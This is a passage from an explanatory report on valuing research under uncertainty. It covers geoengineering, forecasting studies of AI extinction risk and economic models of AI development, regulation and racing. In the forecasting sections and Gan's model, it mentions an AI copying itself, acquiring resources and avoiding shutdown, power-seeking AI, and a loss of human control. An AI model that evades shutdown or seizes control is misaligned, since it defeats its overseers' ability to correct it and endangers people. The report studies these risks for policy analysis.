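Harding and colleagues answer the moral hazard objection by treating it as overconfidence and comparing its cost with that of underconfidence. They estimate that a research programme that made everyone completely overconfident until 2050 would do $1.9 trillion of harm, less than half the $4.5 trillion that removing a third of the uncertainty is worth. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate calculations and an overconfident planner might ignore the research. It also assumes that people correct their mistake in 2050. If an industry had grown up around geoengineering by then and lobbied to keep it, the cost could be much closer to the estimates for permanent overconfidence.

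An unbiased planner can also cut emissions too little. The social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, sets the best carbon tax. In Meier and Traeger's model, expecting to use geoengineering lowers this cost by 25 to 40% for a fully rational planner. If the trial then fails, the tax goes back up, but the earlier emissions are already in the air. Meier and Traeger take this as a reason to research and test geoengineering sooner, because excess emissions build up for as long as the planner counts on geoengineering that won't work.

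All these estimates also depend on how much damage warming does. In Meier and Traeger's model, roughly doubling that damage more than doubles the net benefit of geoengineering and raises the gain after learning by about half, from 0.09% to 0.14% of output. With moderate climate damages, learning about the harm done by the sulphur is worth more than learning how well it cools, but with higher damages the two are worth about the same. Harding and colleagues left uncertainty about that harm out of their model, so they may have undervalued research on it.

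### Political risks and a newer estimate

Harding and colleagues acknowledge that better information could do harm when many governments, rather than a single planner, make the decisions. For example, it could give one country the confidence to start geoengineering alone and so set off a conflict. Governments might also ignore the research. ARIA, a British research agency, funded two studies of how governments might negotiate over geoengineering, which it describes in *Who decides?* (2026). Participants tended to give more weight to strategic competition and national sovereignty than to climate concerns, and they often overlooked the scientific experts.

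*The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) includes some of these risks. In its model, a country badly hurt by warming threatens to act alone, and geoengineering begins when warming reaches 2°C. Each year after that, the programme has a 0.5% chance of stopping for good, which would bring back the warming and permanently lower productivity. The prospect of geoengineering also lowers carbon prices and weakens the incentive to invent clean energy and carbon removal.

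Even so, they find that having geoengineering available raises welfare by the equivalent of 0.015% of consumption today. The gain is small partly because cheap fusion power or carbon removal often arrives before anyone needs geoengineering. If neither has arrived by the time warming reaches 2°C, the gain at that point is 0.193%.

These figures measure the value of having the option, not the value of information about it, but they help show which research could change a decision. Hartzmark and Shue vary several assumptions, including the damage from warming, the speed of invention and the harm from stopping. Geoengineering remains beneficial in almost all of these variations, so learning which is right would not change a yes-or-no decision about allowing it, although it might change when to start and how much to use. The answer changes when programmes last only about 25 years on average and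 stopping does serious harm even at moderate carbon levels. A government deciding whether to support a ban would therefore gain most from research into how long a programme is likely to last and what would happen if it ended suddenly.

Hartzmark and Shue argue that people who expect geoengineering to be disastrous should support research too. A country suffering from extreme heat has its own reasons to go ahead, and evidence of harm to the world as a whole may not stop it. To dissuade it, research would have to show that the country itself would be worse off with geoengineering than with continued warming.

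## Forecasting questions about AI extinction risk compared with an oracle

Harding and colleagues could value geoengineering research because they had a model of the climate and the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) relied on people's judgement instead when it looked for informative questions about whether AI will cause human extinction. In two studies between 2022 and 2024, its researchers asked forecasters how much the answer to a nearer-term question would change their estimate of the risk. They then compared the change from this imperfect information with what an oracle could provide by giving perfect information about whether the catastrophe will happen.

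### Turning interviews into questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 interviews about the probability that AI will cut the world's population below 5,000 before 2100. Twenty-one interviewees were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate short-term forecasts. Interviewers asked each person to name events, usually for three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. These events form a "conditional tree", in which each one makes extinction more or less likely.

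FRI staff turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. One interviewee, for example, feared that AI would exclude many people from an important part of public life. The answer to the resulting question is "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of 1% of the population for a year, keep 5% of citizens from voting in a national election, or do one of several similar things.

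Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They estimated the probability of a "yes" answer and the probability of extinction given that answer.

### How the studies measure information

Let $p$ be a forecaster's probability of catastrophe and $c$ their probability that the answer is "yes". A "yes" would move their estimate to $p_1$ and a "no" would move it to $p_0$. The studies define the value of information as

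$$\text{VOI} = c\,D(p_1,p) + (1-c)\,D(p_0,p)$$

$$D(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new estimate equals the old one and grows as they move apart. An oracle would move the estimate to 0 or 1. Its VOI is $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is the entropy of the forecast, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. A question's score is its VOI as a percentage of this maximum.

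Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who ran the second study, give the example of Alice in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%. The divergence is 0.0184 for a "yes" and 0.0062 for a "no", so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0062 = 0.0104. The maximum VOI for someone at 20% is 0.5004, so the question scores 2.08%.

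A 2% chance of consulting the oracle, and otherwise learning nothing, would score about the same. For comparison, the Webb telescope's planned observations of 2024 YR4 would have scored about 48% on whether the asteroid would hit the Moon, based on the reconstruction of the astronomers' forecast given earlier.

### Nine times as informative

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

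Both sets score low in absolute terms. The interview questions for 2030 average about 1.2% of an oracle, and the popular ones about 0.1%.

The comparison also favours the interview questions because staff chose several of the 13 interview questions for the high ratings the same eight superforecasters had given them in the one-minute round. They chose the website questions mainly for popularity. One interview question that staff picked at random from the lower-rated half scored 0.02%, below seven of the ten website questions. We should therefore not expect a typical question among the 75 to have a ratio of nine.

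One person's answers also strongly affected the averages. The question about AI locking people out of public life averaged 3.55%, the highest score for 2030, because one superforecaster's answers gave it a score of 25%. This person thought the event had a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of the extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without this person's answers, the question would have averaged about 0.5%, and the average for all the interview questions for 2030 would have fallen by about a third.

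McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, and four to six of them answered each question. These experts put the extinction risk at 17% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters, and the two groups found different questions informative.

| Event | Score for superforecasters | Score for concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.3% | – |
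| AI locks many people out of public life by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts expect cheap pathogens that could cause extinction | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human aims | 0.4% | 14.7% |

With so few people, no difference between individual questions was statistically significant within either group. The table is stronger evidence that a question's informativeness depends on who is asking than that any particular question is best.

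### Two groups that disagreed

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups debated for eight weeks and looked for questions that could settle their disagreement by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

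The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the median pair of opponents, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in percentage points |
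|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, find that it should shrink by 5.35%, and apply that percentage to the gap. Averaging the two possible gaps directly, with their compromise probability of 22% for a "yes", gives a reduction of about 1.0 points.

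How much the gap between Yael and Blake is expected to shrink depends on whose probability of a "yes" one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the gap would not shrink on average, because she can't expect her own estimate to move in a particular direction. With Blake's 15%, it would shrink by 1.8 points on average, because he thinks a "no" is more likely than she does. A "no" would lower her estimate, while a "yes" would push the two further apart. Blake's estimate would hardly change with either answer, so they would converge mainly because Yael had been wrong about AI's progress.

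Questions about 2030 may settle so little of the disagreement because much of it is about later dates. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median probabilities were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

### What 5 to 10% of an oracle means

Rosenberg and colleagues identified the most informative question for each person. At the median, that question was 5.3% as informative as an oracle in the concerned group and 9.5% as informative among the sceptics.

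These figures probably overestimate what people would learn. Each is a person's best score out of more than thirty questions, most of which they had considered for only about ten minutes, so a careless answer will often have inflated it. No single question for 2030 scored nearly as high across a group. The best had a median of 2.4% for the concerned participants and 1.2% for the sceptics.

Both of those questions were about other people's opinions. The concerned group would learn most from hearing that prominent AI safety researchers had halved their risk estimates, and the sceptics from hearing that superforecasters had raised theirs. Learning from other people's opinions may be sensible, but it doesn't tell a funder what to study, because somebody else would have to find the evidence first.

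The same percentage also represents different amounts of information for different people. An oracle would give about 70 times as much information to someone who puts the risk at 25% as to someone who puts it at 0.1%, because the second person is already almost sure of the answer. So 10% of the oracle's information for a sceptic can be much less than 5% for a concerned person.

### Movement in belief and improvement in a decision

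The studies' "value of information" depends only on probabilities and does not measure the gain from making a better choice, so Howard's objection to Shannon's measure also applies to it.

Suppose the 20-unit programme from the high-or-low example could halve the risk from AI, which again makes the break-even level 4%. The first two rows of the next table use the questions that Rosenberg and colleagues made up to illustrate their 5% and 10% results. The third row is another made-up case, and the fourth is for the superforecaster who gave the 25% score.

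| Risk estimate now | Chance of "yes" | After "yes" | After "no" | Score, as a share of an oracle | Value for the programme, in units | Value of an oracle, in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 5.2% | 0 | 15 |
| 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 9.5% | 0 | 4.8 |
| 3.9% | 50% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.0 | 18.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.48 |

The person at 25% might lower their estimate by three quarters but would still fund the programme, and the person at 1% might more than triple theirs but would still turn it down, so the answer is worth nothing to either of them. A 5% chance of consulting the oracle would get almost the same score as the first question, but would be worth 0.75 units to that person.

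In the third row, the estimate moves by only half a percentage point, but this is enough to cross the break-even level. If the answer is "yes", the person funds the programme, for an expected gain of 2 units. The chance of a "yes" is even, so the question is worth 1 unit. The other three questions are each worth less than that, although the first scores 25 times as high.

(The table uses the earlier oracle, which assumes that nobody acts. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a crystal ball that foretells the actual outcome, which would already reflect whatever people went on to do.)

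Changes in two of the superforecasters' estimates show the same thing. Both roughly quadrupled their estimates of the extinction risk between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, but only the second crossed 4%. One of Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics made a similar point about policy, arguing that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity call for the same response because both are "too damn high". If so, closing the gap between the groups would be worth little to a government.

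The belief-based measure is easier to defend when nobody knows which decision the information will inform. Consider people who should act if the risk is above some level $t$, and who lose $t$ by acting needlessly and $1-t$ by failing to act. Entropy is the sum of their expected losses over every possible $t$, with extra weight on levels near 0 and 1:

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p) = \int_0^1 \frac{\min\{(1-p)\,t,\;p\,(1-t)\}}{t(1-t)}\,dt$$

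A high score therefore means that the question would help with a broad range of possible decisions, though perhaps not with the one a particular person faces. For a programme that halves the risk, the question in the first row has value only if the programme costs between 31 and 148 units, and the question in the second row only if it costs between about 2 and 17.

A score of zero is more informative for a decision-maker, because an answer that never changes the estimated risk can't move it across a break-even level. Six questions had no value to the median person in either group, including whether the American economy will grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government will require tests of AI systems before their release. Research with a score of zero could still affect a decision if it showed that a programme works much better than people thought, which would be a reason to fund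 it even if the risk without the programme stayed the same.

Combining questions can also help. McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about every combination of answers to four of the best questions. Their average risk estimate, by then 0.94%, would rise about elevenfold if all four feared events happened, well past 4%.

### How far to trust the stated forecasts

All these figures rest on what people say they would believe in circumstances that have not arisen. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often began with inconsistent answers, such as a higher probability for two events together than for one of them. The survey software prompted them to correct this, which makes the numbers consistent, but people still might not change their minds by the stated amount. There is also little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately several decades ahead.

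The answers don't measure the effect of bringing an event about, either. The concerned group's median estimate was 9% if governments enforce a pause of at least six months in AI development by 2030, and about 22% if they don't. This difference doesn't show that a pause would remove more than half of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants took into account everything else the event would suggest about the world, and a world that agrees on a pause is probably more careful in other ways. A new regulation could instead raise estimates if people took it as a sign that AI had become alarming. A government choosing a policy needs to know the policy's effect, which these forecasts don't separate from what its adoption would signal.

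### Since the studies

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the study's questions and conditional forecasts to the public in August 2024. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, covers the debate between the two groups. FRI has also set up a standing panel of AI experts, which it announced in *Introducing LEAP*. A discussion of that announcement records a correction that shows how much the wording of a forecast matters. FRI had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid.

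Most of the questions in the detailed surveys have deadlines in 2030 or later, but events have already changed the likely answers to some of them. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. AI systems have since solved many open problems in mathematics. Neither group expected this to change the risk much. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was slightly lower if it happened. The most informative website question was whether OpenAI would announce by June 2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI disbanded the team working on this in 2024, which makes a "yes" much less likely.

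McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same forecasters again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their estimates move as they said they would. Even then, it will be hard to tell which event changed their estimates. The superforecaster whose estimate rose from 1% to 4.2% changed it before any surveyed question reached its deadline.

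## AI development while the danger is still uncertain

The forecasters in those two studies did not expect to agree on the risk from AI by 2030, but governments have to set policy in the meantime. Economists have modelled this problem with a single planner who decides how fast to develop or adopt AI, or how much to spend on making it safe. Their models differ in what the planner doesn't know, how the planner could find out, and whether the planner aims for the best average result or a guaranteed limit on the risk.

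### When a low estimate already justifies action

If a programme is worth funding at every plausible risk level, learning the level is worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner (2026) make an argument of this kind in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine an AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over society's main decisions. The economy might then grow by 30% a year, but the AI might cause human extinction. They ask what share of consumption people should be willing to give up every year, forever, to remove that danger.

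In one low-risk case, there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if that doesn't happen, a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid both. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would give up 25%. These results assume logarithmic utility, so every doubling of consumption is equally valuable.

The share is large because extinction would cost people the whole of a very rich future. For an immediate risk $p$, the share $w$ that the planner would pay is given by

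$$1-w = e^{-p\,(\ln C_0 + g/\rho)}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\rho$ the discount rate and $C_0$ today's consumption, as a multiple of the level at which life is no better than death. The published figures imply that $C_0$ is about 47,000. The bracket then comes to about 20.8, so removing a 1% immediate risk is worth 19% of consumption a year.

The tree can also include a programme that costs 1% of consumption every year and halves the immediate risk. With these values, the programme is worth funding if the risk is above about 0.1%. A planner who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 50% should fund it either way, and so has no reason to pay for research to find out which it is.

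Growiec and Prettner go further and argue that even the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate, which is below 0.01%, would justify paying 10% of consumption. This doesn't follow, because their two 1% risks apply only once an AI has taken over, and their illustration of LeCun's view gives a takeover a probability of 0.5%. With that probability included, removing the danger is worth about 0.14% of consumption a year. This is too little to justify the programme in the tree, though for the United States alone it would still be over $25 billion, compared with the $50 million that Growiec and Prettner cite for spending on catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

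The level of risk can therefore matter. Suppose it is either 10% or 0.01%. The planner should fund the programme unless they are more than 99% sure that the risk is 0.01%, so most people could act without further research. Research could still save them money by showing that the programme is unnecessary. If the two levels are equally likely, perfect information is worth about 0.45% of consumption a year.

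Whether to develop such an AI at all is a harder question. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for 30% growth. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, as Growiec and Prettner think realistic, the limit is 0.28%. Many expert estimates of the risk lie between these limits, so the answer depends more on how much people value becoming richer than on whose estimate is right. The 0.28% limit also assumes that today's consumption is 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. If it were 100 times that level, the limit would be about 6%.

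### What a planner would pay and what they should spend

Willingness to pay is the most someone would give to make a risk disappear. No amount of spending can eliminate the risk entirely, so the best amount to spend depends on how much risk each extra dollar removes. The earlier example with adjustable spending, where a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units, shows how the two amounts differ.

| Risk | Most the planner would pay to remove it | Best amount to spend |
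|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 23.0 |
| 2% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 |

At a risk of 1%, the planner would pay 10 units to remove the risk but should spend nothing, because even the first unit would save no more than it costs. If spending had no effect on the risk, the planner should spend nothing at any level of risk.

Growiec and Prettner conclude from the willingness to pay that the world spends far too little on AI safety. The gap they report between willingness to pay and actual spending is so wide that they may well be right, but their conclusion also requires an estimate of how effective safety research is.

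### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. If a disaster reveals the harm, a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back.

The planner learns simply by waiting. If $\mu_0$ is the prior probability that a disaster will ever happen and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the probability after $t$ years without one is

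$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - \mu_0}$$

Acemoglu and Lensman start from a 20% probability that the new technology is dangerous and assume that, if it is, disaster arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The planner in their model lets the least dangerous sectors switch to the new technology first, and the others follow as the probability falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

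In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more promising technology takes longer to spread. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth also means greater possible harm. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices less. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

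Some of the delay comes from the example's assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, rather than from the danger. Under that assumption, the model's formula implies that no sector should switch for the first 18 years in the slower-growing case or the first nine in the faster one. A technology that was already much better would spread sooner.

The model also assumes that the planner knows how much damage a disaster would do in each sector. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out this assumption and asks what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates the danger. In the model, such a regulator would hold back a useful technology for too long.

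### Learning by adopting

In that model, the planner learns just as much by waiting whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI. Its model has two periods, and if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

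Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 unit per period and does 4 units of damage if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the planner can't learn from adoption, they should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. At 28%, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.12 units in the first period. But if adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, the planner can withdraw it if it is and otherwise gain another unit in the second period. That makes the second period worth 0.65 units on average, which more than makes up for the expected loss in the first.

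The next table gives the best share to adopt in the first period. In the laboratory rows, researchers have a 50% chance of detecting harm without any adoption. (The figures come from the payoffs in Gans's model, because some of the formulas derived from them contain algebra errors.)

| How the planner learns | Can adoption be reversed? | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
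| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0 |
| By adopting | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By adopting | No | 69% | 42% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0 |
| In the laboratory | No | 0 | 0 |

When adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm is 20%, the planner should adopt AI in over two thirds of the economy if that is the only way to learn about the risk, and nowhere if people can learn about it in a laboratory. Gans gives different advice from Acemoglu and Lensman because they disagree about where the evidence comes from and whether people can undo a mistake.

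The case for learning by adopting is strongest for the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a government could observe and then limit. It doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to use the lesson in the second period. Wide use could still help if smaller failures gave reliable warning of larger ones, but Gans's model includes only one kind of harm.

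### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't reverse what it has done. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may bear less of the harm or take more of the gains than society does.

They show that the regulator should cap the scale of the technology at each date and revise the cap as evidence arrives. The cap should equal the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the company using only its own information. If the company knows nothing more than the regulator, no policy can do better. If the company knows more and chooses to stay below the cap, society does at least as well, because a company that cares less about harm than society does will hold back only when it has good reason to. The cap therefore gives the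 best worst-case result across everything the company might know or want. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper, reaches a related result for research and development. In its model, a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by charging a fixed tax up to a hard quota. A regulator who is also learning can adjust the quota as its beliefs change.

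Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say what the speed limit should be. A regulator who expects to learn a lot by waiting would set a low limit, as Acemoglu and Lensman's planner would, and one who thinks people can discover the harm only by using the technology might set a high one. The limit could also be lower if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

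How much safety extra time would buy is the main unknown in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In this model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The hazard is the monthly rate at which an irreversible loss of human control could occur:

$$\text{hazard} = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

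Here $F$ is the capability of the best model and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term is the danger of running that model, and the second is the danger of building a stronger one, which grows with the speed of progress $\dot F$. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. Nobody knows how much a month of safety research adds to $S$.

Before learning whether the risk is high or low, a regulator commits to two limits. The first is a *hazard ceiling* of about 4.9% a month for three leading companies together, or 1.6% each. The second is a *deadline*, which requires each level of capability to arrive within 12 months of when it would at full speed, because a rival country might overtake a leader that waited longer.

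In Gan's model, going at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Without safety knowledge, just running the final AI would create a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard almost six times. At the model's central estimate of research productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The regulator has 30 months, so if productivity is below 57% of that estimate, no policy can meet both the deadline and the hazard ceiling.

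Gan's solution is to learn first and then resume development. For a year, the company stops improving its models and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the full-speed path a year late. The company's computing power quadruples in that year, so repeating the path takes only an eighth of its computing power instead of half. In the "spare-compute" version, the rest also goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30. With this version, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any policy can keep both.

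| Policy | Productivity, as a share of the fitted value | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | 0 |
| Spare-compute | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| Spare-compute | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest learn-first policy | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

The 75% and the first 8% are for different productivities. At 69% of the fitted productivity, the danger at full speed would be above 75%, so comparing the two figures understates how much the policy helps.

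The ceiling alone would be a weak guarantee, since a hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months would mean a 77% total risk. The plan's actual risk is much lower because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. The plan also relies on early safety research still working on later models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models improve, the spare-compute policy can't meet both guarantees even at the fitted productivity.

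### What evidence about safety research could save

A regulator who can't rule out a productivity of 69% needs the spare-compute policy, which reduces five-year services by 13%. If evidence showed that productivity was at least the fitted value, the company could learn for only 7.5 months and then give customers about 39% of its computing power, which would reduce services by 4.1%. Such evidence could therefore cut the loss by up to 8.9 percentage points. The remaining 4.1% is lost by keeping the promises at the fitted productivity, and only higher productivity could reduce it.

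Most of the saving comes from serving customers during the later development. Keeping the full year of learning but giving customers more computing power afterwards would lower the cost to 5.0%. Shortening the year of learning as well would lower it by only another 0.9 percentage points.

The 8.9 points are the gain from one favourable result, so they are not an expected value of information. If a study had a 50% chance of giving that result and would otherwise change nothing, its expected gain would be about 4.5 points. Gan gives no probabilities for productivity, so nobody can calculate the EVPI from the model alone.

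The saving also comes with more risk. At the fitted productivity, the less strict policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe and the spare-compute policy leaves 2%. Moving to the stricter policy gives up about 1.5% of the company's five-year services for each percentage point of risk removed. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would readily accept this, since they would give up 19% of *all* consumption, every year, to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction. This planner would keep the spare-compute policy even after good news about productivity, and so would save nothing. A regulator who is satisfied once the hazard is below the ceiling would make the saving.

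The 18 months, the 75% risk and the year's lead are judgements by one group, the AI Futures Project, rather than measurements. Gan also fitted the productivity to the group's view that a strict safety regime could cut the risk to about 40%. Gan notes that median estimates of the risk in surveys of AI researchers have been only 5 to 10%. A lower full-speed risk leaves the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the ceiling stayed at 4.9%, the first threshold would fall from 57% to about 35%.

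### Choosing by expected value or by guarantee

Gan's regulator must keep both promises at every productivity it can't rule out, however unlikely. Someone choosing by expected value would give an unlikely productivity little weight. The high-or-low tree shows how much this difference in decision rules changes the value of research.

Suppose a government promises to keep the risk at or below 6% under every risk level it can't rule out. The high level is 10%, and the programme would halve it to 5%, so the government must fund the programme even if the high level is very unlikely. With a 20% prior probability of the high level, its expected loss is 30.4 units, compared with 20.8 for a government that follows expected value and rejects the programme. Research helps the first government only if the results can rule out the high level.

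| Study, at a prior of 20% | Value when choosing by expected value | Value under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 20% misses, 20% false alarms | 1.68 | 0 |
| 30% misses, no false alarms | 4.2 | 0 |
| No misses, 30% false alarms | 1.32 | 10.9 |
| Perfect information | 6 | 15.6 |

Under the guarantee, a study that sometimes misses a high risk is worth nothing, because a "low" result can't rule out a high risk. A study that never misses one is worth over eight times as much as it is without the guarantee. Perfect information leaves both governments with the same expected loss of 14.8 units, so it is worth more under the guarantee only because that government's default has a higher expected loss.

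Real studies rarely rule anything out completely, so the regulator has to decide how small a probability counts as ruled out. The cost of the guarantee can depend heavily on that decision.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a third criterion, minimax regret. The regret of a policy is how much worse it does than the best policy for the true state of the world, and the regulator picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regulator doesn't know how safety research works and has to fix the shares of computing power in advance. Gan finds that the regulator loses little by committing early unless safety research also makes AI more capable.

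This limits the value of information too. The EVPI is the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve, so whatever the prior, it can't exceed the largest regret of the policy the regulator picks. If that regret is small, perfect information can't be worth much. The result covers only policies with constant shares, and information might be worth more to a regulator who could change the shares over time. Gan's two papers are consistent, because a hard ceiling can make a small difference in productivity decisive, while a regulator who is reducing risk within a budget may do nearly as well with the same policy in every case.

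### When developers are racing

All these models have a planner or regulator who can control the pace. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) instead considers two developers racing to deploy a very powerful AI, where the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. In that case, learning that the catastrophe would be worse than they thought doesn't slow either developer down.

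For example, suppose deploying first has an expected prize of 30 units, and whoever deploys creates a 10% risk of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 1,000. A developer's expected payoff is 30 − 100 = −70 units if it deploys first and −100 if it lets its rival deploy. Deploying first is therefore better by 30 units, and the difference would still be 30 if each developer lost 10,000 in a catastrophe, because the expected loss is the same whoever deploys.

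This depends on the rival going ahead anyway. If holding back gave a 40% chance that nobody would deploy, waiting would be the better choice, worth −60 units. A worse catastrophe would strengthen the case for waiting. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to cooperate before the race begins and a large enough danger can make restraint stable. Evidence about the risk may therefore be worth more before a race starts than during one. During a race, it could still matter if it led governments to adopt either of the two remedies Tan proposes, which are making developers liable for the harm and sharing the prize between them.

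## When more information does not help

Learning more about the danger would neither help nor hurt Tan's racing developers. According to a well-known theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who gets it before choosing. I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. Leonard Savage had discussed the same idea in 1954, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also proved it in a note published decades after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

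The theorem sets a lower limit of zero on the value of a study, and perfect information sets the upper limit, or ceiling. The two limits rest on similar assumptions:

- The information is free, and getting it does not change the risk.
- The decision-maker has a single prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.
- They maximise expected utility both before and after seeing the result.
- Their choice does not affect which state of the world is true.
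- Nobody else changes their behaviour because of the information.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) adds a condition to Good's theorem on how probabilities sum over infinitely many possibilities, and lists who showed that the theorem fails without each assumption. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. The high-or-low tree shows which of the two limits fails in each case.

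### Buyers who dislike risk

Both limits still hold for a risk-averse buyer, who maximises expected utility but is hurt more by each further unit of loss than by the last. *On the Value of the Tail Event Information* (Bakır, 2025) considers a buyer who can ask whether an uncertain profit exceeds some threshold, and proves that they would never pay more for an unreliable answer than for a reliable one. But risk aversion can greatly raise or lower the price they would pay for either answer.

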